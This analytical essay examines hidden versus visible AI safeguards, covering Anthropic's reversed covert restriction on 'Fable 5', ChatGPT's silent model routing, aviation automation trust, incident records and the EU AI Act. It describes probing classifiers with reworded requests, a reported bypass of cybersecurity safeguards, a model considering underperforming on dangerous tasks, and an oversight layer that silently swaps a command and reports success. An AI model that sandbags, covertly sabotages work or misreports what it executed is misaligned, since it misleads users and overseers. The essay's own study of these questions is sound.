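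Steering vectors and retrained weights also leave little to investigate afterwards. The model produces only the weakened answer, so investigators would have to run the request again to see what the full answer would have been. A layer that rewrites an agent's command, by contrast, can log both the proposed and the executed action.

### The reversal

The backlash began within hours. Some critics objected mainly to the restriction. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Others, including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to the secrecy. Ball called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for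 monopoly.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, although this would frustrate users. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier and a visible downgrade for AI research, as it had for those subjects.

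Anthropic soon did that. It announced the change late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests now fall back visibly to an Opus model. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a category of reason by default, but can choose an automatic fallback instead. Their customers learn of the refusal or fallback only if the developer tells them.

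Even when the user can see a fallback, the model that takes over may not be told about it. In *Fable and Mythos*, the blogger thezvi quotes a user who thinks that in Claude Code, Opus 4.8 receives Fable's reasoning without any message about the switch. If so, Opus would continue from reasoning it didn't produce, much like an agent that continues after an oversight layer has rewritten its command.

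Anthropic kept the restriction itself. In the system card, it says it worries about accelerating other developers who build equally risky systems, perhaps without equal safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) that the company also gave commercial and national-security reasons. Its terms forbid using Claude to build competing models, and it doesn't want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the US and its allies in chips and the software that runs on them. Silicon Canals describes a narrower target than the original wording suggested, limited to data pipelines for frontier-scale models and low-level software for certain non-standard chips.

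People can dispute these reasons, but they are all reasons for withholding help. An open refusal would also withhold it, so these reasons don't justify hiding the safeguard.

### The probing argument

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the reason Anthropic gave developers for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be built to withstand probing, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could release Fable quickly with very few false positives.

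When fallbacks are visible, the sender learns from each response whether that wording worked. If every new wording has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 50 has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works.

The usual defence is to block more than necessary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only the margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. A hidden safeguard doesn't reveal where its boundary is, so it can use a smaller margin and block fewer harmless requests.

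thezvi quotes people who used Fable's fallbacks to learn about the model during its first three days. One of them tested whether Fable could trigger the classifier on purpose. These users seem to have been curious rather than hostile, but a rival could use the fallbacks in the same way.

Safeguard misses can also have serious consequences for a developer. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Anthropic says the method exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It doesn't say whether the fallback notices helped Amazon's team. Whether or not they did, a developer will probably prefer a wide safety margin after an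 episode like this.

Hiding a safeguard slows probing but doesn't prevent it, because weaker answers eventually show up in the results. Suppose the safeguard cuts the share of test tasks that Fable solves from 80% to 60%. A rival comparing the two rates would need about 80 tasks for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Checking one wording would therefore take about 80 requests instead of the one needed if the safeguard were visible, and checking 50 wordings would take about 4,000. The output would cost about $2,000, assuming 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) per answer and Fable's launch price of $50 per million output tokens.

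A rival AI company could easily afford that, although thousands of similar requests might lead Anthropic to close its account. A graduate student who got one disappointing answer would not know why. Secrecy therefore works best against users with few resources, who were not the ones Anthropic was most worried about.

The case for secrecy is stronger against people who are copying a model. They collect its answers as training data, often in bulk and against terms they have accepted. Weakening the answers makes the copy worse, and the copier isn't relying on them for medical advice or working code. Lambert accepts in Interconnects that Anthropic is within its rights to act against copying, and says many people already expected companies to withhold their best models for this reason.

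But a researcher who collects thousands of answers for a benchmark may look like someone copying the model, and errors in a copied model also affect anyone who later uses it. Anthropic used a visible fallback for distillation and hidden safeguards only for questions about AI development, where a rival's request can look just like a student's.

### Did visible fallback bring more false positives?

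When Anthropic reversed its policy, it warned that users might see more false positives. At launch, it had reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, so the visible safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. The hidden safeguard was supposed to affect 0.03% of traffic. This difference fits the probing argument, but it could also arise because a session can contain many requests and because far more people ask about health or computer security than about training frontier models.

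The visible safeguards stopped many harmless requests. On the Wednesday after launch, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable "What is protein?" and got a downgrade. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch so that people could use Fable for other work while the company refined the classifier.

When Fable returned on 1 July, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admits that this classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In August, Anthropic made its biology classifier less restrictive by rewriting its rules with advice from experts and retraining it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about lab results and symptoms now usually get through, but Anthropic still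 blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

None of these figures covers the AI-development safeguard alone. Its visible version had been in use for at most two days when Anthropic suspended Fable, and the cybersecurity classifier had changed by the time Fable returned. Either change could therefore have caused a rise in fallbacks after July.

The biology update shows that a visible safeguard need not stay as broad as it was at launch. Narrowing it took Anthropic about two months, which supports the company's claim that robust visible safeguards take time. It also suggests that the main benefit of secrecy is an earlier release. Broad safeguards remain, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, still describes extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity.

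### What a user can't do about a hidden safeguard

A user who sees a mistaken downgrade can reword the request, try another company's model or complain. By the time Understanding AI published its article, "What is protein?" was getting a normal answer. When a mistaken downgrade is hidden, users don't know to complain, so Anthropic would hear about fewer of its mistakes. Users also can't check Anthropic's claim of "very few false positives".

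Visible notices also help researchers interpret their results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests AI models on command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable's runs triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus, which explains why Fable scored lower than Mythos although they are the same model. If Fable's other runs matched Mythos's average, the runs that switched to Opus scored about 70%, well below Opus's usual score. Perhaps the affected tasks were harder, or changing models partway through lowered the scores.

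With the weakening hidden, an outside researcher would have recorded Fable's lower score as its real ability. This is a particular problem for researchers measuring how much AI can speed up its own development, because they have to test models on exactly the tasks where Anthropic had chosen to weaken Fable. They would have underestimated the risk that Anthropic gave as a reason for the safeguard. Anthropic can give selected evaluators an unrestricted model, but other researchers would have no reason to suspect that their results were wrong.

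Users also can't distinguish deliberate weakening from an ordinary failure. Suppose Fable gives a poor answer to 10% of difficult requests by itself, and the safeguard makes every answer it affects poor. If w is the share of a user's requests that the safeguard weakens, the chance that a given poor answer was deliberate is

w / [w + 0.1(1 − w)].

| Share of requests weakened | Chance that a poor answer was deliberate |
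|---|---|
| 0.03%, the average for all traffic | 0.3% |
| 3% | 24% |
| 30% | 81% |

Most users are in the first row and should blame the model for its mistakes. But nobody outside Anthropic knows which row applies to them, so someone working on AI training might reasonably suspect sabotage whenever Fable makes a mistake. The safeguard therefore reduces trust well beyond the 0.03% of traffic it affects.

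Models can also hold back without instructions from their developer. Anthropic found that a version of Mythos 5 without the usual harmlessness safeguards sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of potentially dangerous biology tasks.

The system card also assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude could undermine research at other AI developers. If one of those developers had caught Fable giving poor help with a training system, it could not have told whether Anthropic had ordered this, Fable had done it on its own, or Fable had made a mistake. When a safeguard secretly weakens a model's help, real sabotage can be mistaken for the safeguard or for an error.

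### The model's own concerns

Anthropic also considered how the hidden safeguards affected the model. It studies "model welfare", which covers the possibility that an AI system has experiences or interests that matter morally. Nobody knows whether current models do. In section 7.6 of the system card, Anthropic describes two concerns it tracked while developing the safeguards.

Early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls "apparent distress". Anthropic then monitored the model's outward behaviour and internal activity, and found no more apparent distress with the launched version of the safeguards than without safeguards.

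The other concern was that the safeguards might violate Mythos 5's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documentation about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. According to thezvi, the welfare effects of changing a model while it runs also came up in longer interviews, as did a request that Anthropic apply its welfare process to such changes. Mythos 5 prefers the visible fallback that replaced the hidden safeguards, but still expresses some concerns about it.

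thezvi finds the result on distress hard to believe, and takes it as a reason to doubt Anthropic's other welfare measurements. The prototypes had certainly given a warning. But Anthropic changed the safeguards before launch, so the problems with the prototypes don't show that the final version caused distress. Mythos 5's stated preferences are weak evidence too, and the model itself repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its reports against its internal states.

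The reasoning failures matter even if the model has no experiences. Anthropic wanted to make Fable less useful on a few subjects, but its first attempts disrupted the model's reasoning in ways the company hadn't planned. Users would have seen only that the model had stopped working properly.

Mythos 5 also criticised the related practice of letting businesses give Claude another name and personality. Anthropic argues in its guidelines for the model that this isn't deceptive because the rules for doing so are published. Mythos 5 objected that most users haven't read them, and that "honesty-to-the-system is not honesty-to-the-person". The same objection applies to a hidden safeguard described on page 13 of a long safety document. Anthropic disclosed more than Boeing, which left MCAS out of the pilot manuals, but users still couldn't tell when the safeguard was acting.

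### ChatGPT's unannounced switches

OpenAI had faced a milder version of the same complaint nine months earlier. On 2 September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Later that month, users of the older GPT-4o model reacted strongly to its responses, and OpenAI explained that it had begun testing this routing.

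Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that ChatGPT decided this separately for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

OpenAI's silent switch did less to betray these users' trust because it was meant to give them a better answer, whereas Anthropic was trying to give some users a worse one. The switch was also urgent because, as heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* notes, OpenAI faced lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had assisted a teenager's suicide. Telling someone that the system had judged them to be in distress might embarrass them or make them stop talking.

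But people in distress are unlikely to ask which model is answering, because they would first have to suspect a switch, perhaps from a change in tone. heise also found it unclear how emotional a conversation had to be before ChatGPT switched models. Someone who used GPT-4o for ordinary personal conversations could not have predicted a switch.

OpenAI could have put the model's name beside each answer without giving a reason. Users could then have seen that another model was replying without having to read a judgement about their mental state. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list GPT-4o as retired from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. That ended switches away from GPT-4o, but whenever a chatbot chooses between models, the question remains whether to tell users which one is replying.

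### Refusing openly without helping attackers

An open refusal doesn't have to explain everything. When Fable refuses a request from outside software, the refusal gives a category, such as cybersecurity. A developer can then send the request to another model without learning which words triggered the classifier. Someone asking for help with a forbidden subject mostly needs to know that they won't get it, unlike a blocked coding agent, which is looking for a permitted route.

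An attacker who gets even a bare refusal knows to try again, but the company can limit the number of attempts. If an account loses access after ten fallbacks, and each wording has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance of finding one that works falls from 92% to 40%. However, attackers can open more accounts, and an honest biologist might have used up ten fallbacks in a morning under Fable's original safeguards.

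Verified access would help the biologist more. Anthropic plans to let vetted researchers use its most capable models for biology, and it could offer similar access to academics who study AI training. That would reduce false positives without hiding anything, but Anthropic would then decide who may study its models, and some of those researchers' work might embarrass it.

A company that still insists on hiding individual interventions could at least tell each affected account afterwards that some answers in a given period were weaker, without saying which ones. An attacker would learn much less from this than from an immediate notice. A research team would know to repeat its tests with another model before publishing, but a team that had already used the answers to build a training system might have wasted weeks of computing time.

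## Operator trust in systems that take control

Many users objected when Anthropic and OpenAI changed how their chatbots answered without saying so at the time. F-16 pilots, by contrast, have come to trust software that takes control of the plane. But operators can also trust a system too much.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is the behavior that follows. Someone with calibrated trust relies on a system where it is reliable, and checks it or takes over where it isn't.

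*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) names two ways operators' trust in automation can go wrong. Misuse is overreliance, in which people stop monitoring automation that still needs monitoring. Disuse is neglecting or switching off automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms.

Aviation has examples of both overreliance on automation and reluctance to use it. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports an American safety committee's warning that overreliance on the autopilot can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides for air safety investigators, discusses pilots' reluctance to use automation in connection with a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed seven Marines and four National Guardsmen.

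An operator's trust in a system can be right on average but wrong for particular tasks. Suppose a checker judges 99% of file deletions correctly but only 60% of network requests, and sees equal numbers of each. A developer who thinks of it as about 80% reliable is right overall but will double-check too many deletions and too few network requests.

### How Auto GCAS takes control

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground when they are disoriented, distracted or have blacked out in a hard turn. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), and it entered service in late 2014.

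Earlier systems only gave warnings, which are no use to an unconscious pilot. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings, or turned the systems off, because so many were false alarms.

Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its position, motion and performance and compares the path with a stored map of ground heights. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. It acts only at the last moment, after an alert pilot would normally have reacted.

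The height at which that moment comes depends on the dive. By the pull-out formula given earlier, a 5 g recovery at 450 knots takes about 590 feet from a 30° dive and about 2,110 feet from a 60° dive, not counting the time to roll upright. A fixed-height alarm would therefore come too early in the shallow dive or too late in the steep one.

The developers therefore measured the margin in seconds. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe how pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their own comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The developers used the results to define a "nuisance budget", the time between the point when pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance and the point when even the hardest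 pull would only just clear the ground.

Pilots can see a takeover coming. Two chevrons on the head-up display, a transparent screen in front of the pilot, move closer together as the danger grows. A conscious pilot will then feel the roll and the 5 g pull. Pilots can override the system or switch it off. In airliner terms, it is a soft limit, although it intervenes much more forcefully than a stick shaker.

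The design has three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an open-source version for other aircraft, explains that because of this order, the software does nothing if it can't verify the data from its orientation sensors. Acting on unverified data might fly the aircraft into the ground. MCAS had no such safeguard. When the system stops acting, however, the pilot is unprotected and needs to know it.

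According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in tests without a failure. If those tests were representative, the true failure rate is very likely below 0.2%. But test pilots set up the dives on purpose, so the tests don't measure how often the system would interfere with ordinary missions.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated official page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli division gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The true total may well be higher, since Lockheed's page still describes June 2019 deliveries as planned. Israel is now buying the system for its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy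 is about to install it on two types of jet.

### What changed the pilots' minds

Pilots resisted Auto GCAS fiercely during its development. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on it, says in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* that their opinion reversed completely within weeks of its introduction. A field study from 2015 to 2018, covering about 500 F-16 pilots, found a slower change. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results:

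| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust | Had experienced an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high in all groups | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and early errors made them unsure of it. Some units flew with it switched off, and others turned it off when flying close to another aircraft. Technical information about what had caused an error helped. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that pilots attributed faults to the hardware, which probably protected the software's reputation.

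The crashes that Auto GCAS prevented did more than anything else to raise pilots' trust in it, especially one in 2016. A student pilot from an Arizona squadron lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and Auto GCAS levelled the wings and began to pull up. He regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself. The head-up display video of the incident became well known among F-16 pilots.

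Even in the third year, about two-thirds of the pilots had never experienced an activation, so most of their trust must have come from such stories and from training. The F-16 also has a button that makes the computer recover the aircraft on demand. In *Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, Jedick describes a flight in which the pilot rolled upside down at about 20,000 feet, entered a 30° dive and pressed it. Instructors had pilots practise with the button so they could get used to an automatic recovery well away from the ground. A developer could get to know a coding agent's oversight layer similarly, by running the harmless test commands suggested earlier.

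Pilots seem able to tolerate nuisance activations if they understand them and they don't happen too often. The 15 test pilots Lyons and colleagues interviewed said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. But in the second year of the field study, operational pilots' trust rose even as they grew more concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation. By the third year, pilots could predict the problem and work around it, and a fix was coming.

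The field study had no comparison group, and the saves, the training and the pilots' knowledge all increased together, so we can't say how much each contributed. AFRL also helped develop the system it was studying. *Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019), based on a survey of 142 F-16 pilots, found that pilots who considered the system useful were much more likely to use it. The causation could go either way, since pilots may also learn that the system is useful by using it.

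High trust brought a new risk. Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots might use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could fly, and so take bigger risks. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing (diving to fire at targets on the ground). This may be a sensible use of an accurate display, but AFRL's estimate that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths seems to be based on past accidents, and it may not hold if the system has changed how pilots fly.

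### Does showing the reasons help?

The field study can't show what difference the chevrons made, because every pilot in it had them. Controlled experiments can compare people who see a system's reasoning with people who don't.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator with an aid that diagnosed icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw its confidence at each moment, and they had fewer stalls. They were also more likely to change their response to the ice when the first one didn't work. In a later experiment, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people direct several unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent. When the agent's display included its reasoning and uncertainty, trust and performance improved, and workload did not increase.

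Other experiments have had worse results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI assistant about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve their joint performance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 people and also found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on the incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

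Better overall scores can hide this problem. Suppose an assistant gives yes-or-no advice that is right 90% of the time, and people accept 80% of its good advice and 50% of its bad advice. They will get 77% of the answers right. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, the score rises to 85%, but people catch 40% of the assistant's mistakes instead of 50%. A developer who approves an agent's commands is there mainly to catch mistakes, so these explanations would make the developer worse at that job.

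Results with AI agents are similar. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks, some of them risky. The agent worked well when it had a good plan and the user helped carry it out, but people easily trusted flawed plans that looked plausible. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, however, people approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt included the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps.

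The results most likely differ because Hossain's prompts contained facts people could check, while a plausible plan or a fluent explanation mostly gives them a reason to agree. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer some support for this, having found in experiments that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to verify. A permission prompt should therefore show which files a command will delete before it shows the agent's reasons for deleting them. Anthropic already withholds the agent's arguments from its classifier, and people are probably at least as easy to persuade.

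### What trust depends on

Whether operators leave a system switched on probably depends most on how rarely it activates falsely. In an FAA-sponsored study, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) treat limiting nuisance activations, alongside safety, as a condition for approving the system on small civil aircraft. In the earlier example of an oversight layer for coding agents, more than four in five blocks were mistakes, so a developer who trusted each block as F-16 pilots trust a recovery would be relying on the layer too much.

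Operators can trust a system that gives no notice when it acts if they learned about it beforehand. No message could have reached the unconscious student, and most F-16 pilots came to trust Auto GCAS before it had ever acted for them. Developers rarely see the disasters that a block prevented, so a company could show them real cases. These should include cases the layer missed, because showing only the successes would raise trust without calibrating it.

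Telling operators about an intervention when it happens seems to do more to calibrate their trust than to increase it. Pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study did better with current information about the aid's reliability than with an overall figure, because they could tell when to doubt the aid. A generic warning that a command "may be unsafe" doesn't help a developer decide when to doubt the classifier, but a warning that the classifier couldn't determine which folder the command would delete gives them something to check.

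The effect of the override is harder to judge, because every F-16 pilot in the study could use it. It may have made the system easier to accept, and pilots seem to have kept trusting the system because they could work around nuisance activations. But some units also turned the system off in the first year, when they knew least about it, and lost its protection. For a coding agent, letting the developer approve one blocked command would keep most of the override's benefit, and the oversight layer would still check the next command.

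## Records and responsibility after an override

A developer who approves a blocked command takes on some of the responsibility for what it does. The developer's share depends on what the oversight layer had found and what the prompt showed. A few weeks later the developer may not remember either, so the best evidence is what the software recorded at the time.

### What an investigator needs

In another version of the "clean up old branches" example, the oversight layer can replace commands. The agent proposes deleting the old branches on the shared server. The layer silently substitutes a command that deletes the matching branches on the developer's own computer, then reports success. One of the deleted branches held a week of work that the developer had never copied to the server.

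The oversight layer chose the command that deleted a local branch, but nothing in the agent's transcript indicates this. The transcript shows a command to delete remote branches and a message that it worked. An investigator who has only the transcript, and finds the remote branches intact and a local one missing, would probably conclude that the developer deleted the local branch by hand.

| Record | Question it answers | Answer from the transcript alone |
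|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | What did the agent choose to do? | Delete the remote branches |
| Executed action | What ran? | Delete the remote branches (false) |
| The layer's reason | Why did the layer change the command? | None |
| Version of the classifier, its instructions and its settings | Would the same request end the same way today? | None |
| What each person saw and answered | Could the developer have prevented it? | Only the agent's report of success |

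The layer should save the material that the classifier read along with its stated reason, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what led to its verdict. Investigators can then run the case again, preferably many times, since Cursor found commands that its classifier sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked. If a classifier wrongly allows a command one time in ten, 20 independent reruns have an 88% chance of reproducing the mistake at least once. Rerunning the case works only if the company has kept the old version of the model.

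The log has to cover approvals as well as blocks, because when the classifier misses a dangerous command, there is no override to record. The investigator needs to know whether the classifier judged the command safe, a standing rule let it skip the classifier, or the developer approved it. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also found that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks. An entry reading "approved by user" could therefore refer to a click from weeks earlier, during a different task.

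A complete record can also leak secrets. If the layer removes a password from a command and then logs the original command, anyone who can read the log can read the password. The layer could instead log a keyed fingerprint, a code computed from the password and a secret key. An investigator with the key can check whether a particular password was in the command, but can't read the password from the log. The log also has to be somewhere the agent can't edit it.

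### How aviation reconstructs an accident

Airliners carry crash-resistant recorders for cockpit sound and flight data, and the data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours. US rules require it to store the pilots' control inputs separately from the positions of the control surfaces. Investigators can therefore compare what a pilot asked for with what the aircraft did, just as they would compare an AI's proposed action with the one executed. On Lion Air 610, the recorder also stored automatic trim separately from the pilots' trim inputs. Otherwise investigators would have seen the stabiliser moving back and forth without knowing which movements came from MCAS.

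The software version mattered at Bilbao, where simulations reproduced the accident with the aircraft's own software but not with an earlier version.

Flight recorders don't capture everything the crew saw. On Air France 447, the data recorder saved the airspeed shown on the left side of the cockpit, but not the airspeed shown to the pilot flying, who sat on the right. BEA recommended adding cameras that film the instrument panel. Pilots' unions have long opposed cockpit cameras, partly because they fear the images will reach employers or the press. A coding tool can save the exact text of a prompt without a camera, but an employer could use the saved response times to rate its developers.

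Countries also separate the search for causes from the search for someone to punish. Under Annex 13 of the international convention on civil aviation, accident investigators work only to prevent further accidents, and US law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. This gives witnesses less reason to stay silent. Manufacturers usually take part, because they know the aircraft best, but they don't write the conclusions. The arrangement can still fail, as when the Ethiopian investigators left out the evidence of a bird strike.

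Nobody would expect a public body to investigate a lost branch. But the company that made the oversight layer usually holds the classifier's records, and it would rather find the agent's instructions or the user at fault. Developers would depend less on the company's account if they could download the complete record of their own sessions.

### What Congress required after MCAS

Recorders help only after an accident, so after the MAX crashes the US Congress also changed what manufacturers must disclose beforehand. The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) covers any system that changes an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, or that operates a safety-critical function needed to control the aircraft. The manufacturer must give the FAA the system's design details, intended functions and possible failures. It must also disclose any handling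 problem that would violate the rules if software did not correct it, which is very close to the reason MCAS existed.

The flight manuals must describe how such a system works and what the crew should do when it fails. A company that knowingly violates these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the price of an airliner. The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these systems on the company's behalf.

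Congress also addressed the assumptions about pilots that Boeing had relied on. The FAA can no longer leave certain safety findings on critical systems to the manufacturer until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour, except in routine matters. Senator Cantwell's office, in *Division V*, a summary of the law, lists further requirements:

- For significant changes to an existing airliner design, manufacturers have to assess how a single failure affects the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times.
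- Pilots with different levels of experience, from US and foreign airlines, have to evaluate new aircraft.
- New airliner designs need a central alerting system that helps pilots decide which warning to deal with first.

The summary also blames the FAA, which misunderstood how MCAS would operate because it had not reviewed the MAX's design changes at the level of the whole aircraft.

The FAA first applied the disclosure duty through an interim policy. In January 2024, it proposed a rule, *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, that would require manufacturers to keep disclosing such information after their first submission.

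Under the disclosure duty, an automatic correction such as a yaw damper's can remain silent in flight if the regulator and the pilots know about it in advance. A similar rule for coding agents would require companies to describe every way their oversight layer can block or change a command, and what users should do when it makes a mistake. Anthropic's original safeguard for Fable 5 would have met only the first requirement, because users couldn't tell when it was acting and so had no procedure to follow.

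### How the criminal case against Boeing ended

Prosecutors accused Boeing of deceiving its regulator rather than causing the crashes. They charged it in January 2021 with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, according to the Department of Justice's case timeline, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit's ruling on petitions by victims' families, explains that the charge concerned two employees who had allegedly misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. On the day they filed the charge, prosecutors also filed an agreement to defer the prosecution, in which Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged.

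In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. The two sides then negotiated a plea deal, which Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that December. In May 2025 they signed a new agreement not to prosecute, and the court cancelled the trial date.

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. Under the deal, Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures (Fortune, 2025). It could choose its own compliance consultant and would have no independent monitor. O'Connor said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026), but that he had no authority to reject it.

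The Fifth Circuit turned down the families' petitions on 31 March 2026. It found that prosecutors had not violated the families' right to be consulted and that it lacked jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May it declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

Boeing never stood trial on the charge, but the department tried one employee, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never told him about the change that made MCAS more powerful.

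Boeing made a clearer admission in civil court. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died on Ethiopian 302, was in a public courtroom when Boeing accepted 100% responsibility for the crash. More than seven years had passed since the accident, and for most of that time investigators had known from the flight data what MCAS did, so good records can establish what a machine did long before they establish who is responsible.

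### What European law requires

The rules on logs and human oversight in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, mainly where the AI is a safety component. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

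| Article | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system automatically logs events that help identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions tell deployers about the system's limits, its human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs |
| 14 | Provider | People can monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it |
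| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months |

None of these articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies often retrain their classifiers, so they will need to know when retraining counts as a significant design change.

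Even a system that meets Article 12 might not produce a useful override record. The article sets out what the logs are for, but lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. It doesn't expressly require logs to record both the action the agent proposed and the action that was executed. Article 14 mentions a person overriding the AI system, not an oversight layer overriding an agent. But a layer that hid its interventions from the person in charge would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, because that person has to be able to monitor the system and notice when something is wrong.

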